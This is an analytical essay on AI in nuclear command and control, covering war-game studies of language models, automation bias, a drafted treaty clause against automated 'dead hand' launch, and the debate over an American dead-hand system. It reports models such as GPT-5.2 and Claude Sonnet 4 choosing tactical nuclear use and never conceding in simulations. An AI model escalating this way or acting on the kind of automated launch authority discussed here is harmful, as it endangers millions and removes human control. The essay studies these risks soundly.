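How much it matters that people accept advice depends on the advice. Several recent studies have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated nuclear crises.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

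| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs a correction because Payne built in random accidents that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

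Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than anything else. In games without a fixed end, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of cases and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. Still, a President who faces incoming missiles always has a deadline, and a model that was cautious in tests without time pressure might advise differently under it.

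The rules of Payne's game also favored escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Using nuclear weapons did not in itself lose the game. A model good at finding winning moves would probably have escalated whatever its attitude to nuclear war.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice rather than having them play a game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in many variations, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five options to a named country: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended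 nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a long game gives the model many chances to use a weapon and a question gives it only one. But the gap is so large that neither figure can serve as a general measure of how dangerous the model's advice would be.

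The models also gave inconsistent answers. They answered the same escalation question identically in all five runs only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

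Their study has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether human advisers would be more cautious or more consistent. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. Payne summarizes it as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive. However, its game had no nuclear options, and its models are now old.

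It is also uncertain why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to escalate from a literature mostly about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible but untested. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game with AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows the cause.

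Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between models provide data about the models, not about the people who would decide in a real crisis. Analysts run war games to see how humans reason under pressure, but these games have no human players. They cannot show whether a President would follow the advice, ask for more information, or ignore the machine and call a general. They also cannot show how a military system would behave after its builders had trained it on secret data and restricted what it could recommend.

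The automation bias experiments did not simulate a nuclear crisis, and the war games that did had no human participants. *AI nuclear integration*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests automation bias in a nuclear setting, but its second experiment used language models in place of people. A convincing test would put experienced officers in a realistic alert, give them AI advice that was sometimes wrong, and count how often they noticed the errors.

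### The launch step and the stages before it

Some analysts think the commitments focus on the wrong stage. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. If nearly everyone agrees on that, the greater danger may lie in the warnings and recommendations that reach the human. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, discussed how to manage these risks three weeks after the Lima statement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls automation bias the main danger in teams of people and machines.

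Another concern is that promising human control makes it easier to bring AI into everything before the launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of StratCom, wanted AI to help process large amounts of sensor data, and TechSpot quotes him saying that a human decision must stay in the loop "to maximize the adoption of these capabilities". He was defending human control, but on this view the human's presence partly justifies the automation.

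A calculation with invented numbers shows how both stages matter. If ten false warnings reach Presidents in a century, and they wrongly launch on one in a hundred, the expected number of accidental wars is 0.1. If better software cuts the false warnings to two, but Presidents have learned to trust it and launch on one in ten, the expected number rises to 0.2, even though a human still decides every time. If a Design D machine receives the original ten warnings, and one time in five nobody cancels the launch, the expected number is 2.

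A person at the launch step does not remove the danger, as the critics say, but the same calculation still supports a ban on automatic launch, because a person who doubts a false warning can stop a launch only if the system cannot launch without a human. People caught the errors in 1960, under Carter and in 1983. Guerra calls a legal requirement for human oversight "essential but insufficient", and the Arms Control Association calls the existing commitments "meaningful first steps" that leave other risks open. A ban is also easier to check from the inside, because reviewers can establish whether a system launches when nobody responds but can only estimate how well a President would judge a warning.

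For the United States, the critics are probably also right that the larger risk now comes from AI in warning and advice, since AI is already entering the warning systems and no official has proposed an automatic launcher. That is a reason to add rules for those uses, but it does not weaken the case for a ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), by Herbert Lin, describes real benefits from AI in planning and maintenance, provided that people still use their own judgment in critical decisions.

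Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop similarly worried more about AI output that supports a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about output that people can check without time pressure. An AI assessment of incoming missiles is clearly the more worrying kind. The Posture Review's word "informing" covers that assessment, but the Department of Defense has not specified how much time or independent information the human in the loop must have.

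## How to write a commitment that excludes launch by silence, and whether states should

A government could keep most of the existing promises and still build a dead-man system. Many of the promises restrict only artificial intelligence, and nearly all can be read as satisfied by a decision made before the attack. A drafter can close both gaps in a few sentences. Whether governments should accept them is a harder question, because they would require Britain to change its sealed orders, and two American deterrence specialists argue that the United States needs an automatic system of its own.

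### Building the clause

The simplest starting point is "A person must carry out the launch." This rules out Design A (automatic) and Design D (veto window), because both can launch if no one acts. It allows Design B (last crew) and Design C (sealed orders), because officers perform the last step.

That sentence would still permit some arrangements. One is the war room computer that sends a valid order when the President misses a deadline, because missile crews would still carry out the order. An officer could also launch one command rocket that then fires missiles across a country without their crews, as Perimeter was built to do. The drafter must either require a person at each launch site or accept that one act can launch every missile. The word "launch" also doesn't cover bombs on aircraft. According to War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, early B-52 bombers carried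 a system that would have detonated their bombs if the crew were incapacitated and the plane sank below a set altitude. "Launch or detonate" would cover such a device.

The next requirement is "That person must decide at the time." Taken literally, this would require every missile crew to make its own decision, so the ordinary American procedure, in which the President decides and the crew obeys, would fail. A better version requires an authorized person to decide after the attack or warning, and other people to carry out that decision. The war room computer fails this test because nobody decided anything. A submarine commander whose letter orders retaliation also fails, because a prime minister made that decision, perhaps years earlier. A letter that tells the commander to use their own judgment passes.

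Design B meets this requirement only if the crew has real discretion. One test is whether officers would be disobeying an order if they saw every condition met and still did not launch. If so, they are only carrying out a decision their leaders made in advance.

A government could still claim that a President who watched a veto clock run out had decided, at the time, to launch. It could also tell a crew to treat loss of contact as the order to launch. The wording "Silence or loss of contact is never an order" rules out both, and adding "a missed deadline" explicitly covers veto clocks.

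However, silence could still authorize someone to launch. Under Eisenhower's instructions, a general who could not reach the President gained the authority to choose, and nothing in the wording so far forbids that. A stricter variant would say that silence is never an order "or an authorization". Only this variant rules out all four designs. Under it, only people who already held lawful authority, such as a President's successor, could order a launch after an attack on the capital.

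The last addition is "by any automated means", which covers a machine made of a timer and sensors, whether or not it counts as AI. But every modern missile launch uses automatic equipment once the crew has turned its keys, so the clause should forbid machines that replace the human acts and allow machines that respond to them.

Put together, a model clause could read:

> The state will launch or detonate a nuclear weapon only if an authorized person, informed of the situation at the time and free to refuse, decides to do so, and people carry out that decision. Silence, a missed deadline or loss of contact is never an order. The state will not replace any of these human acts with automated means, whether or not they use artificial intelligence.

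Published proposals contain parts of this. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), which laureates and other experts adopted in July at a meeting hosted by the Vatican, states that "an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon." That covers simple machines as well as AI, but it doesn't settle when a person must decide. A defender of Design A could therefore say that the President made the final decision when arming the system. The treaty the declaration calls for would cover only the "reckless integration" of AI.

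At the same meeting, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposed something closer to an engineering rule. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) asks nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems that block any step toward nuclear use without human approval. One example is keeping the AI that supports early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. An auditor could check that separation more easily than a commander's state of mind. The proposal's weakness is that a President could give "approval" in advance. In September, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) applied the firebreaks only to "AI-enabled actions", which would leave out the timer.

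### What Britain and Russia would give up

The table shows what each addition would require of the two countries whose known or reported arrangements come closest to launch by silence. The entries are interpretations of the invented wording, and those on Russia depend on disputed accounts of Perimeter.

| Wording added | Designs it removes | Cost to Britain | Cost to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must carry out the launch | A and D | None | None if duty officers launch the command rockets, unless every missile also needs a crew |
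| An authorized person must decide at the time | C, if the commander only follows orders; B, if the crew has no discretion | Letters could no longer order retaliation | Duty officers would need the freedom to hold fire |
| Silence is never an order | Any version that treats inaction as a decision | None beyond the row above | Lost contact could no longer oblige the officers to fire |
| By any automated means | A and D built without AI | None | Perimeter could not escape the clause by being old |
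| Stricter variant: silence is never an authorization | All of B and C | The letters could only forbid a launch or hand the submarine to an ally | Perimeter would have to go |

Britain could comply with the model clause by changing one of the options that prime ministers reportedly have. Instead of writing "retaliate", a prime minister would have to write that the commander may retaliate after judging the situation. This would weaken the human *political* control that Britain has promised, so a government that cares most about democratic control could reasonably prefer the old letter.

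What Russia would give up is harder to estimate. If Hoffman is right about the duty officers, Russia might only have to give them discretion, and some of them may already have it in practice. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that a few former Soviet officials deny that the system ever became operational. If they are right, Russia would give up nothing. But Yarynich claimed that leaders who trust Perimeter can wait, and the stricter variant would take away that benefit. The follow-up article in War on the Rocks gives a similar account of why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Without it, Russian leaders might rely more on firing on warning. This is a good reason not to press the stricter variant on Russia by itself.

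### The argument for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make the best-known case against such a clause in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that the United States designed its command system to respond to missiles launched from deep inside Soviet territory, which took about half an hour to arrive. Russia and China are now fielding weapons that are faster or harder to detect, such as stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and change course. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. An enemy might also aim its first weapons at the command system. The President could then have no time to learn of the attack, choose a response and send the order, and an enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike.

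Their answer is for the President to decide in peacetime how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it best, and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would assess the incoming attack and determine the reply. It would not have to wait for explosions or a break in communications. A clause that dealt only with silence would therefore not cover their system, but the requirement for a person to decide at the time would forbid it.

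They considered three other options. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of its leaders. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that those rivals had equally short warning and a reason to negotiate.

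The proposal is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI "is no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. They also recognize that a machine can't learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a program learned the board game Go. They write that, whichever remedy the government chooses, their main concern is that the time available for a decision is shrinking.

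Five years later, they argued more firmly in a follow-up that cites China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine and the growth of North Korea's arsenal, and describes the proposal in more detail. After each election, the President would work through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the President of the response chosen for the scenario closest to the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorize the launch itself. In a crisis, the President could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy, hoping to deter an attack.

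The follow-up also responds to the worry about errors by proposing that several algorithms of different design perform each task, with a person stepping in if they disagree. This would catch a flaw in one algorithm, but it would help less if all of them received the same false data. It also relies on a person being available, which is doubtful during an attack so fast that the President needed the automatic mode.

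They point out that Presidents do not take part in the regular exercises and so would face a choice they have never practiced. Manual mode and presidential rehearsals would address this. This part of their plan deserves support whatever one thinks of the rest, and the model clause permits both measures.

### Whether warning time has really shrunk

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that the new Russian weapons change little. The Avangard glide vehicle follows an unpredictable path, but over long distances it is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so leaders would have more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities but could hardly reach StratCom's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia wants these weapons to get past American missile defenses,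 as Vladimir Putin has openly said.

He is persuasive about the weapons he discusses, but he does not deal directly with a hypersonic cruise missile fired from close to the coast. If such a missile can arrive in six minutes, no President will make a considered choice before it lands. That would justify an automatic launch only if the United States had to fire before impact. O'Brien notes that missile submarines are always at sea and can retaliate afterward. Retaliating after impact is in effect the first alternative Lowther and McGiffin considered, and much of what it requires already exists.

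The harder problem is ensuring that someone survives to give the order. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and submarines that carry a letter of last resort. The model clause would allow an American President to write such a letter only if it left the commander a real choice, and the stricter variant would ban it altogether. A drafter who wants to win over people like O'Brien therefore has a reason to choose the model clause over the stricter variant.

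His other objection is that a machine would have unreliable information in a crisis. The pieces on a Go board are always where they appear to be, but an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and conventional fighting would disable some of them. O'Brien admits that people would struggle with this too, but he doubts that software would do better. He also argues that nobody can hold a computer accountable for killing millions.

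### Deterrence and the value of ambiguity

A second argument for automation, independent of warning time, is that a system that retaliates even if the leadership is killed removes an attacker's reason to kill them to prevent retaliation. As historical support, Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. They cite no evidence that Perimeter caused the change.

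Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, ran the experiments on automated threats that Payne cites. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), they compare a leader who hands the launch to a computer with a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window and can no longer swerve.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others read that people would. They report that automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would follow through. It made the politicians nine points more willing to back down, although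 they did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable.

The results are modest and somewhat inconsistent, and they concern a country that uses nuclear threats to protect a conquest. Most people doubt such threats because carrying them out would be suicidal, so automation could make them more believable. But retaliation for a nuclear attack on one's own country is already believable. An attacker who planned to kill the Russian or American leadership would have to bet that surviving officers would do nothing after nuclear weapons struck their country. Automation therefore probably adds least to deterrence in the case its defenders emphasize.

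Defenders of ambiguity argue that a government that explains how it would launch may help an enemy work out whom to kill and which communication links to cut. Uncertainty can also deter. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a reasonable chance that an automatic system exists may be enough to make an adversary hesitate. A state that accepted the model clause would lose any deterrence it gained by hinting that it had such a system.

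Most countries seem to lose little by this. A government that adopts the clause reveals that somebody must decide, but not who or where, and it can keep its chain of succession secret. Hints also have drawbacks. In the British experiments, explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, though the vague threats left unclear whether Russia would use nuclear weapons at all, not how it would use them. Members of the public who read about an automated threat also saw Russia as more dangerous, and supported military spending more and disarmament less, than those who read a vague threat.

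Neither study recommends automation. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the danger of malfunction, hacking and misplaced trust is too great, and they want nuclear powers to ban automated launch by treaty.

### How a false silence could start a war

A calculation shows how an automatic system could fail. Suppose a government arms Design A during a crisis that lasts ten days. The leadership must send the machine a signal every 30 minutes, or 480 times in all, and a missed signal counts as lost contact. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions, because nobody outside these programs knows the real ones.

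If each check-in has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when no attack has happened, the chance that all 480 succeed is 0.9999^480, or about 95.3 percent. The chance of at least one false silence is therefore about 4.7 percent.

A false launch requires both a false silence and a sensor error. If the sensors err independently in 1 of every 1,000 false silences, the chance of a false launch during the crisis is about 1 in 21,000. But a power surge, a software fault or a cyberattack could cut the link and corrupt the sensor readings together. If the sensors therefore err in 1 of every 10 false silences, the chance rises to about 1 in 210.

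Requiring a human act to launch multiplies the result by the chance that the crew wrongly launches. The table adds two hypothetical crews to the shared-fault case.

| Arrangement | Chance that sensors err during a false silence | Chance that the crew then wrongly launches | Chance of a false launch in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, separate faults | 1 in 1,000 | No crew | About 1 in 21,000 |
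| Machine alone, shared fault | 1 in 10 | No crew | About 1 in 210 |
| Crew with its own means of checking | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 21,000 |
| Crew that mostly trusts the machine | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | About 1 in 420 |

The careful crew brings the risk back to what it would have been if the faults were separate, but only if it has information the machine lacks, for example from telephoning another base or picking up an ordinary radio station. A crew that sees only the machine's display adds much less protection. In the 1983 false alarm, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the Soviet system gave its warning the "highest" level of confidence, so the display would not have helped Petrov to doubt it.

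The machine's designer could require several missed check-ins in a row. This would nearly eliminate false alarms from random misses, but not from a cut cable, which stops every later signal as well. The assumed failure rate may also be too low for a crisis, the only time anyone would arm the system, because an enemy may then jam radios or attack communications for reasons unrelated to a nuclear strike. If one check-in in 1,000 fails, the chance of at least one false silence is about 38 percent, and with the shared fault the machine acting alone has about a 1 in 21 chance of starting a war.

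A third party could cause the silence on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some players had a cyber exploit against their opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had the exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack.

Giving people a chance to cancel a launch is a weaker safeguard than requiring them to order it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a case in Iraq in 2003 in which an automated American missile defense system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. If the system had needed their order to fire, they might still have given it, but hesitation would have saved the aircraft. According to the same paper, people would have little chance to override a system like Perimeter or calm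 the situation once it was triggered.

The crew might also hold fire after a real attack. If it did so one time in five, again an invented figure, retaliation would be 80 percent likely instead of nearly certain. It is hard to imagine a government that would attack at those odds and be deterred only by certainty, though a defender of Design A would call the gap dangerous.

### Which version to adopt

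This evidence supports adopting the model clause, but not yet the stricter variant. The model clause removes machines that can start a war because a communications link fails, and it leaves governments a way to respond if their leaders die. The stricter variant would also remove the last crew and the sealed letter, which carry less risk of a false launch and may make leaders calmer about waiting. Governments could reconsider the stricter variant once they have lines of succession likely to survive an attack.

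The legal form of a commitment also matters. Kimball considers changeable national policies and executive orders inadequate. Schwartz and Horowitz's proposed treaty would require each party to write the ban into its own law. They accept that outsiders probably could not verify compliance, but they expect a formal promise to give states more to lose by cheating. They also suggest that states threaten sanctions against anyone found building an automatic system.

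Poor verification is a weaker objection to this clause than to a limit on missile numbers, where a cheat gains an advantage. The clause can protect a country even if its rivals break it, because a false launch by the country's own machine would probably bring retaliation. The United States would be safer without a dead hand even if Russia secretly kept one, provided that American submarines could survive a first strike and someone could still order them to fire.

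The argument is weaker for a country like North Korea, which has few forces that could survive an attack and a leader who expects to be the first target. Its 2022 law already requires an "automatic" strike. North Korea would give up more than any other nuclear power by accepting the clause and is probably the least likely to accept it.
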